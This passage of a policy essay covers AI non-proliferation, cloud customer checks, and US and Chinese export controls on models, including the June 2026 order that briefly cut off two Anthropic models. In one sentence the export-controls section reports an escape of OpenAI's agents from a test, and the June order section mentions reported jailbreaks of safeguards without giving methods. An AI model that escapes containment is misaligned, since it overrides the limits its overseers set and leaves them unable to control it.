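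Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to non-proliferation. They argue that non-proliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training is falling, that its protection disappears once a single capable model gets out, and that it concentrates power in the few companies allowed to build such models.

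Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model is the right place to stop misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or trying to steal passwords. The email provider, the browser and the bank have more context, so they would put most of the defences there. In cybersecurity, they expect AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers, because a company can use it to search its own code for flaws before releasing a product.

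The main reply is that the defences may arrive too late. Suppose defenders get a new closed model at once and attackers have to wait L months for an open one as good. If it takes d months to write a fix for a flaw that the model finds, and the number of unprotected machines then halves every h months, the share still unprotected when the attackers catch up is

2^(−(L − d)/h)

If the lag is eight months and writing the fix takes three, five months remain to install it. Out of a million exposed machines, about 31,000 would still be exposed at the end of those five months if the number halves every month, compared with 500,000 if it halves every five months.

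FREAK is a reason to worry about the slower case. The weak encryption behind it had served no purpose since 2000 and was simple to remove, yet it remained in widely used products until 2015. Hospitals, factories and water companies often run old equipment that its makers no longer update. Even if AI can write fixes faster than people can, someone still has to test and install them.

Biology is harder still, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Resilience there depends on steps such as having companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. This screening would be useful whether or not AI makes biological weapons easier to build, which is a strong argument for introducing it now. A determined group might still find a supplier that skips it.

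Limiting the spread of models and preparing for it therefore work better together than the debate between their supporters suggests. A longer lag gives defenders more time, but that time is wasted if they don't prepare. Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls give defenders time, and say the question is how to use it.

Vermeer's preferred approach depends on what it takes to build dangerous AI. If it needs large resources and specialised hardware, parts of the nuclear model could work. If people can eventually build it on general-purpose computers, Vermeer expects aggressive controls to backfire and suggests genetic engineering as a model instead. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety rules. That worked because a fairly small group of scientists agreed about the risks. AI developers have no such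 consensus, and a public call in 2023 to pause the training of the largest models had little effect.

Any agreement on open weights would have to include China, which makes the best open-weight models. Mallaby thinks Washington worries too much about its lead and says nothing about proliferation, and he would consider relaxing some limits on chip exports if China agreed to a joint approach. Chinese developers would have to give up publishing weights, a practice that has won them users around the world. The two governments would also have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish before they are released, because neither could recall the weights afterwards.

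## Customer checks by cloud providers: AI as a hosted service

The companies with the most capable models mostly keep the weights on servers they control and offer the model as a service. Many developers also rent their chips from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. In both cases the host knows who pays, can record how much they use, and can cut them off, whereas nobody can recall weights that strangers have already copied.

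Governments already rely on banks in this way. "Know your customer" rules make a bank check who its customers are, find out who really owns the companies that open accounts, keep records and report suspicious transactions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) details how cloud companies could play a similar role in AI, building on a scheme for customer checks that Janet Egan and Lennart Heim described in 2023. The 2024 paper proposes that cloud companies protect the models they host, keep records on their largest customers, verify what those customers say they are doing, and deny access to chips to anyone who breaks the rules. Regulators would have fewer firms to supervise than in banking, because few companies own enough chips for frontier AI. Most cloud customers use far too little computing power to be relevant to frontier AI.

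A cloud company rents out chips and lets customers run their own software on them. An AI developer instead offers a finished model through an app or a programming interface, and customers can only send it requests.

| | Cloud company that rents out chips | Developer that offers a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sees from ordinary business records | Customer and payment details, number of chips, hours of use, power draw, network traffic | Account and payment details, number and timing of requests |
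| Sees only by reading private data | Code, training data, which model is running | What users ask and what the model answers |
| Can stop | An account, or its supply of chips | A single answer, an account, or the model itself |

### What a cloud company can tell

A cloud company can use its billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done, without looking at anything private. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days could perform at most 7.7 × 10^24 operations, even with every chip running at full speed the whole time, so the company knows that the customer did not use those chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Even a customer who gave a false name would find it hard to falsify the number of chips billed.

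Providers find it harder to tell what their largest customers are doing. Training usually keeps thousands of chips evenly busy, with regular data exchange between them and little contact with the outside internet, while a model that serves the public has constant outside traffic. Software that looks for these signs was 95 percent accurate in tests, but Heim and colleagues warn that researchers mostly created the test workloads themselves, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator.

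Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that it has to report. If its detection software misses 5 percent of those runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other jobs, it will flag nine or ten of the real ones and about 50 others, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false. Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declarations with the technical signs, and investigating only the doubtful cases.

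A cloud company would have to look at a customer's code and data to learn what data the customer used or whether it ran a required safety test. Cloud companies promise not to look without permission unless the law requires it or they need to do so to keep the system running. Chips with a protected area might let a customer prove one fact about a job without showing the code, but Heim and colleagues considered the technique unproven for this purpose in 2024. The technique would also hide anything the customer chose not to prove.

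Enforcement is just as blunt, because a cloud company can easily close an account but cannot single out one dangerous model among a customer's programs without seeing the code. If the customer runs many services on the same account, the cloud company must either shut them all down or do nothing.

### What a developer can tell

A developer can act much more precisely because every request passes through its system. For instance, it can scan for questions about nerve agents and refuse to answer them without blocking the rest of the account. It can also slow down a customer who sends suspiciously many requests, or limit a risky capability to people whose identity and job it has checked.

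This precision requires reading what people write, including their medical worries and business plans. Some business customers negotiate terms that bar the developer from keeping their messages, which protects secrets but leaves less evidence if something goes wrong. Many people use a model through another company's product. The developer then sees the requests but knows only the company that sent them, so it may depend on that company to identify a user.

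Even a developer that reads everything can't see whether someone uses an answer for good or bad purposes. Customer checks help by adding information about the person asking. A request for an exploit is less suspicious from a known security firm than from an account opened yesterday with a prepaid card.

### The proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that the draft rule carried out two executive orders. One, from January 2021, dealt with hackers who rented American servers, used them for attacks, and switched to others before investigators could identify them. The other, from October 2023, added foreign customers who might train large AI models.

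The draft rule applied to American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. It included American resellers but excluded foreign subsidiaries. Someone using a finished chatbot does not choose the software, so the rule would not have covered most developers' interfaces.

Each cloud company would have had to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. For a foreign customer, the company would also have had to verify the identity of the customer and of any foreign person who owned at least 25 percent of it or had substantial control over it. The company could have chosen its own methods, as long as they let it form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the account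 was closed or last used, and to drop any foreign reseller that failed to make similar checks.

Under a separate duty to report AI training, a cloud company would have had 15 days to report a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty would have applied if the company knew about the training or had good reason to believe it would happen, so avoiding the facts would not have exempted it. In one of the draft's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. It has to report the investment if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. The draft left the technical definition of these models to later notices, which Commerce could update as methods improved.

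Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts held by particular foreigners, or by customers in a whole country, after finding a record of malicious use. But cloud companies would have had at least 180 days to comply, long enough for a customer to start and finish a 90-day training run. Heim and colleagues also point out that the government would have had no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later.

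Critics had objected to the plan since 2021, when Commerce first asked for comments. Some said skilled hackers would get past identity checks, and others said foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, warned of harm to a wide range of businesses, to users' privacy and ultimately to national security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

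These objections are much stronger against the checks on hackers than against the checks on AI training. A hacker may need only one cheap server and a stolen identity. Renting 32,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a cloud company can afford to investigate a customer of that size thoroughly. The proposal's main weakness on AI was that it covered only foreigners. American developers were supposed to report their own large training runs under the 2023 order, and Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to check those reports too.

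The proposal appears never to have taken effect. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill suggests that no general duty to report was in force.

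### Renting chips that China cannot buy

By then Washington was more worried about Chinese companies renting the chips they were forbidden to buy. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre operator in a third country could therefore import American chips legally and rent them to a Chinese company.

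The *Remote Access Security Act* would extend American export controls to foreigners who use controlled items over a network. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. Senators from both parties had introduced their own version the month before. The last recorded step for the House bill is its referral to the Senate banking committee, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

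The Commerce Department acted without waiting for the bill. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent is headquartered in one of these countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

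The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a score of about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of full speed for 90 days, they could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over 2 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one.

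The rule brings back part of the 2024 idea for a narrower group of customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's requirement that data centres perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect owners. The hard part is establishing ownership. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. An identity check on the buyer of the chips would have found a company in Singapore. Finding out who used the chips would have required checking that company's customers.

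### Access as a reward

Hosting could also give governments something to offer in a treaty. An AI treaty can't simply copy the NPT's offer of civilian technology, because the same model often has military uses too. In CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggested a way round this problem. Governments would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres used for training, and monitor who trains very capable models. Countries that accepted these limits would get easier access to such models for peaceful work, but wouldn't hold the weights. A scientist could use a model for research, for instance, while the host watched for attempts to design a biological weapon.

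Carl Robichaud, interviewed for the same article, doubted that the incentives would match those of nuclear energy. He said most states value the IAEA for its practical help, which ranges from radiotherapy to building power plants. A country that wants a reactor needs capital and expertise it may struggle to find on its own. Companies already sell access to AI models around the world, and Robichaud saw no clear market failure for an international agency to correct.

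To make access a reward, the members would have to deny it to countries outside the agreement, and American companies would then lose those customers. Refused countries could still download open-weight models that trail the frontier by some months. The offer would not attract the United States or China, which have their own models. It would work best on countries that need the most capable models and cannot build them, but those countries pose the least risk of training a dangerous one.

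Monitored access is also more intrusive than nuclear safeguards. An IAEA inspector learns how much uranium a reactor holds, but the host of a model could read the questions a country's scientists and officials ask. Many governments would want a promise that the host's intelligence services could not see these questions.

### Work that no outside host sees

Customer checks work best when one independent company hosts the whole job, but many jobs aren't hosted that way. A customer can divide the work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a total above the reporting threshold. Banks have the same problem with criminals who split a large deposit into small ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that each company look at the rate of computing as well as the total. A company that supplies 32,000 chips for 30 days sees only a third of a 90-day training run, but it can tell that the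 customer is working at the pace of a frontier developer. If the customer uses several companies at once, the companies can find the total only by comparing records, which means sharing customer information with competitors.

The largest developers may have no outside host. Google owns its data centres, and when Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to the companies that rented them chips. A company that checks its own training runs has little reason to report a violation, and a cloud company that has invested billions in a developer isn't much more independent. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use and add outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on partnerships between cloud companies and developers. The regulator would then be auditing AI companies directly, and would no longer save much work by having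 cloud providers check their customers as banks do.

Stricter rules in one country may also send customers to another. Heim and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments coordinate their rules against money laundering. Countries that fall short risk losing easy access to the American banking system. Similarly, the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that require cloud providers to check their customers. This would give other governments a strong reason to cooperate, as long as they can't get comparable chips elsewhere. But nearly all governments want to stop terrorists from moving money, whereas some may not believe that AI is dangerous and may welcome the business that others turn away.

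Finally, anyone who has a model's weights can run it on private machines, where no host checks the customer. Two rented servers are also enough to run many powerful models, and a cloud company that looks for customers with thousands of chips would overlook such a small rental. Checks on large customers can therefore help control who trains a frontier model or serves it to millions of people, but they do little to stop a small group from running a stolen copy.

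### The power of the hosts

Customer checks would give a few companies a view of everyone else's AI work. The biggest cloud companies also develop or sell AI models, so they would be monitoring some of their own competitors. Records of how many chips a rival uses, and when, could reveal that it is about to finish a new model. The power to suspend suspicious customers would also let a cloud company delay a competitor, and even a suspension made by honest mistake might ruin a small firm. Heim and colleagues therefore want any power to cut off customers to come with formal rules and a right of appeal.

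Governments would also have access to much of this information. Heim and colleagues cite Chinese law, which requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and American surveillance orders that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because the agreements did not protect Europeans' privacy. A foreign laboratory might reasonably conclude that an American cloud company's safety report would also reach American intelligence agencies.

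Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme would cover only a small number of companies running very large computing jobs, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals. This is a good defence of checks on cloud customers, because a regulator can often learn what it needs from how much computing a customer uses. The defence is much weaker for monitoring at the developer's interface, where the users are ordinary people and the evidence is what they wrote. A government could first ask developers to look for weapons designers, then later ask them to use the same software to look for dissidents.

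### Changing a model after its release

Despite these problems, hosting gives governments an option that no weapons treaty could assume, which is to have a system changed or withdrawn for all its users at once. A missile stays where it is until its owner moves or destroys it, and the superpowers needed several years to eliminate the ones that the INF Treaty banned. Users of a hosted model have no copy of it, so if the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can add a filter or replace the weights on its servers, and every customer's next request goes to the changed version. The developer can also withdraw the model completely, as one American company did in 2026 when the government used export controls to require it.

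A mistake in releasing a hosted model is easier to correct than a mistake in publishing weights. Governments could allow a release under conditions and tighten them later, whereas arms control negotiators had to settle most limits in advance. But the developer cannot take back answers the model has already given, including any that a competitor used to train another model.

The same control makes verification harder. A company that can remove a dangerous capability in an afternoon can restore it just as quickly, and a foreign inspector who tested the model in between would find nothing wrong. The control also works only if the developer cooperates or answers to a government that can force it to. The US government can order an American company to withdraw its model worldwide, but a foreign government whose hospitals or ministries depend on that model has no say in the decision. Each time the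 US uses this power, other countries have more reason to want weights they can run themselves.

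## Export licences for AI models: AI as a dual-use good

In June 2026, the US government restricted two AI models using export controls, which require companies to get permission to sell certain items abroad. A dual-use good has both civilian and military uses, as a precise machine tool or a laboratory chemical does. Governments rarely ban these goods outright, because honest buyers need them. They make the seller apply for a licence and refuse it if the buyer or the destination worries them. Frontier AI also belongs to private companies and has mostly civilian customers, so export licensing looks like a closer precedent than a missile treaty.

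### How a licence works

Car makers use machine tools that cut metal along five axes at once to make engine parts, but the same tools can shape parts for missiles. An American manufacturer selling one abroad starts with the Commerce Control List, which defines goods by technical parameters. For machine tools, the main one is how precisely the machine returns to the same position, measured in thousandths of a millimetre. If the tool is precise enough to be on the list, the manufacturer checks the destination, since a tool that can be exported to Canada without a licence may need one for China. It also checks the buyer against lists of restricted companies and asks what the tool will be used for. Almost any item, listed or not, needs a licence if the seller knows it will go into a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme.

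The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licence applications after consulting other departments. It can approve a sale, refuse it, or attach conditions such as a ban on resale. The law also counts some disclosures within the United States as exports. If a company in Ohio shows controlled drawings to a foreign engineer who works there, it has made a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

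Governments coordinate their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree by consensus on what to list. Each member decides for itself which sales to license, and none can veto another's. Because Russia can block changes to the lists, the United States and its allies have introduced some recent controls, such as those on quantum computers, outside the Arrangement.

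An arms control treaty limits both sides and needs the agreement of each, whereas a government can impose export controls alone, within days, and remain free to build as much of the technology as it likes. It usually hopes to delay a rival rather than stop it, because a determined country will often find another supplier or learn to make the item itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead so far, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds, including smuggling.

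Export controls are easy to adopt because a state can impose them unilaterally, but this also limits what they can achieve. They give a rival no assurance about what American laboratories are training, and may convince the rival to try to catch up faster. They also do nothing about accidents inside the exporting country, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test.

### A licence for model weights

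The United States first tried to license exports of AI models in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) summarises the rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, but could still have let foreigners use the model through a website or programming interface.

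The rule often let companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries receive weights without an individual licence, while most other applications faced a presumption of refusal. It exempted open-weight models of any size, since anyone could already download them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because restricting them would achieve little when a more powerful model was freely available.

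This last exemption partly addressed a weakness of fixed limits on computing power: the models they single out do not stay exceptional. Under the rule, a model would have dropped out of the controls once an open model overtook it. But the exemption also meant that the controls could delay foreign buyers only for as long as open models lagged behind. Sebastian Mallaby estimates that lag at about eight months.

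The control never took practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before that deadline, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Industry had objected from the start, though mostly to the limits on chips. Global Times (2025) quotes Nvidia's complaint that the rules "would do nothing to enhance US security".

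So nobody knows how well a licence for weights would have worked. It would have been unusually easy to apply in one respect, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it has used and an official can check the figure against its records. Developers of closed models seldom send the weights to anyone else, so the control would mainly have affected where they could build data centres to serve foreign customers and whether they could share a model with a foreign partner. It would not have stopped anyone from stealing the weights.

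The bureau promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* considered options ranging from a stricter worldwide system to controls on places where smugglers operate. More than a year later, Anthropic's newest models were still free of export restrictions at release.

### Eighteen days in June

In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of a model called Mythos 5. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. This included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched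 both models off for all its customers, including Americans (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

The government was worried about reported ways to jailbreak the models, or get round the safeguards that stop them from helping with crimes or attacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. The Commerce Department did not publish its order or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act, the department can privately inform a company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent such letters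 fairly regularly to chip companies, usually about particular buyers in China, but had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

The order also relied on a broad definition of an export. Anthropic's customers never received the weights, and the department had long held that remote computing was not an export. A defender of the order could argue that if a model can explain controlled weapons technology, it exports that technology when it answers a foreigner's question. The order ended too soon for this theory to be tested much, and testing it would be hard anyway because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review of government agencies.

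A ban on foreigners was also a strange response to jailbreaking, because American criminals can get round a model's safeguards as easily as foreign ones. The order did not bar Americans from using either model, and they lost access only because Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality. If it had already checked its customers' nationality, as banks and cloud companies might, the order would have disrupted its business much less, but Americans could still have jailbroken the models.

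Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick referring to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime.

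People who want stricter control of AI can find much to like in this episode. The government stopped the worldwide use of two frontier models in a day, without a new law or a rival's consent, and the company improved its safeguards within three weeks. A government that discovered a truly dangerous model would want to be able to act this fast.

But a government can also use this power badly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision entirely arbitrary, because it apparently followed a report from Amazon and did not rest on formal tests or an agreed threshold for danger. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some people suspected the government was punishing a company it disliked. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the order averted a serious danger or whether the new safeguards made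 much difference. Other developers could not learn from the order what they had to fix.

### A voluntary review

Earlier that June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which took a gentler approach. Under its main provision on frontier models, a group led by the National Security Agency would design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. Just Security points out that it could not lawfully have created one, because it invokes no existing statute and Congress has not passed a new one.

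Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says it did so under pressure from the administration. According to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the government reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, and Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for information about it.

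Conner's October article for the legal website Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), called the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A licensing system needs a review before release and a penalty for releasing without approval. The executive order provides the review, and every developer saw from the June letter what the penalty could be. A company may lawfully refuse a review, but it will probably agree to one after seeing a competitor lose its best products overnight.

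The description is fair about the companies' incentives, but an ordinary licence also protects the applicant. A machine-tool maker can read the control list, measure its product, apply, and expect an answer. Conner notes that the public does not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, allied governments that test models for safety might see them later than the US government, or not at all.

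Supporters of oversight mostly want the government to give the system a proper legal basis. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the executive order created the basic structure of a workable regime but should have made it mandatory. The constitutional limits are unsettled, because no court has decided whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still recommends building protections for speech into any licensing regime. In Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, the appeals judges objected to unlimited discretion, open-ended delay and the lack of court review, and all three objections would apply to the letter of 12 June.

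### China's list

China published its own proposal on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that are either banned from export or need an export licence. The Chinese journalist 荣 (2026) gives the technical thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, and the table includes some of them.

| Technology | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on "core" national data | Export banned |
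| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Export banned |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Export banned |
| Large models trained on "important" national data | Licence needed |
| Core technology of large models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten | Licence needed |
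| Agents that can plan at least 20 linked subtasks, with at least 90 percent success on each | Licence needed |
| AI that helps find software flaws | Licence needed |

The Chinese draft also covers designs for some advanced AI chips. Its threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in the abandoned American rule, although the two governments had not negotiated a common standard. The draft adds two other tests, so a model that used less computation would still need a licence if it ranked among the best in the world.

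Some thresholds are less demanding than they look. If an agent completes each of 20 subtasks with 90 percent probability, and one failure ruins the job, it will complete the whole job with probability

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or about one time in eight. Good agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so a real one would probably do better. Even so, a threshold at this level could cover many ordinary commercial products as well as the few agents that would be dangerous in foreign hands.

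The draft does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, where the Chinese company keeps the weights and control of the model. According to AsiaOne, separating access from transfer could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight of transfers of the technology itself. Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, but the October draft does not go that far.

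It also leaves out technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, since a licence could not recall copies already released. According to 荣, this exempts the published version of Kimi K3, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is smaller but ranks in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the size limit, but it would not be exempt because it is closed.

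It is less clear how the controls would apply to a powerful model that its developer has not yet published. The exemption covers technology already in the public domain, and the commerce ministry separately promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. Together, these suggest that a developer might need approval before first releasing a model above the thresholds. If so, the Chinese government could stop the most dangerous open-weight releases, which neither the January 2025 rule nor the American framework attempts to do. But if the final rules exempt publication itself, developers could avoid the controls by publishing.

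The ministry said the controls were partly meant to stop AI from generating malicious software that could threaten critical infrastructure. China also wants to keep valuable technology and companies at home. In 2025 the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent developed in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The draft would require permission for similar transfers of ownership or rights when they involve listed technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes the economist Cui Fan, who says regular updates can stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. Controls designed to keep valuable technology in China may not cover the models most dangerous to the public.

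The details may still change. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and companies must register certain transfers until final rules take effect. An earlier revision, completed in December 2023, took a year to finalise after the draft. It cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134 (Covington, 2023), and according to Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*, the ministry had withdrawn some restrictions that were too broad.

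### What crosses the border

These cases differ most over what an AI company actually exports.

| | Sending closed weights abroad | Giving foreigners answers from a hosted model | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | Licence above 10^26 operations, with exemptions | Not covered | Not covered |
| US order of June 2026 | Licence for the two named models | Licence for the two named models | Not covered; both models were closed |
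| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Licence or ban for listed technology | Not covered | Not covered |

Model weights fit export law fairly well because they are a file that a company either sends or keeps, much like the drawings of a machine tool. Controlling their export addresses the danger that a foreign government or criminal group could run a copy without supervision.

Services are a worse fit for export licensing. No good leaves the country, the customer may be anywhere, and one account may serve an entire company with staff of many nationalities. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. An exporter of machine tools has to investigate a few dozen buyers a year, whereas a popular model has millions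 of users who may each ask for something different every minute. If governments only want to stop dangerous answers, rules on safeguards would do this more directly and would also apply to domestic users.

### Goods that change after classification

A machine tool's precision hardly changes after it leaves the factory, so officials can measure it once and rely on the result. An AI model's risks are less stable. In the case of the June order, the government apparently objected to how easily users could defeat the safeguards, and it lifted the controls after Anthropic improved those safeguards. A limit based on training computation would have applied equally before and after the improvement, because adding a filter does not change how much computation went into training the model. A model can also become more dangerous without being changed, if someone discovers a new way to jailbreak it.

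China's ranking test would track capability better but be hard for companies to plan around. A model's place in the top ten depends on what competitors release and on who compiles the ranking. Hogan Lovells explains that a Chinese exporter first gets a letter of intent and then has up to three years to sign a contract and apply for the licence. A model that was among the world's best when negotiations began would probably be obsolete by the end of that period.

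Officials can revise control lists or write to individual companies when technology changes, and a letter takes much less time than amending a treaty. But companies then lose the predictability that makes licensing tolerable. A workable system for AI would probably have to classify a model together with its safeguards, review it again after major changes, and set a deadline for each decision. Such a system would be more like a safety regulator than a traditional export office, and would need staff who can test models.

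### When buyers can go elsewhere

An export licence gives a government influence only if buyers have no good alternative. Stratfor warns that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals develop their own and sell them abroad. Rhodium Group, a research firm, described the American chip controls of 2023 as a similar gamble that allies would eventually cooperate and that the United States could innovate faster than China could replace its technology. Models are easier to replace than chips. A company that loses access to an American model may be able to switch to a Chinese one within days, while building a new chip industry takes many years.

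The American framework does little about this problem. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models and relies on developers' cooperation, which the government can't expect from laboratories in adversarial countries. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. The strictest American controls may therefore fall on the companies that already cooperate most, while open models, which can't be withdrawn, remain available to everyone.

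Supporters of controls can reply that even a temporary delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control once the weights are public. This favours restricting chips or unreleased models, and using short, targeted restrictions rather than permanent ones.

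Longer delays would require the United States and China to withhold the same kinds of models from the same buyers. Nuclear suppliers coordinated their exports in a similar way after India's 1974 test, when the rival superpowers both feared the spread of the bomb. The American and Chinese governments have each proposed a licence for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so negotiators have at least one common definition to start from. But each government drew up its controls partly to protect its own industry from the other, and Chinese companies gain customers abroad whenever an American model becomes unavailable.
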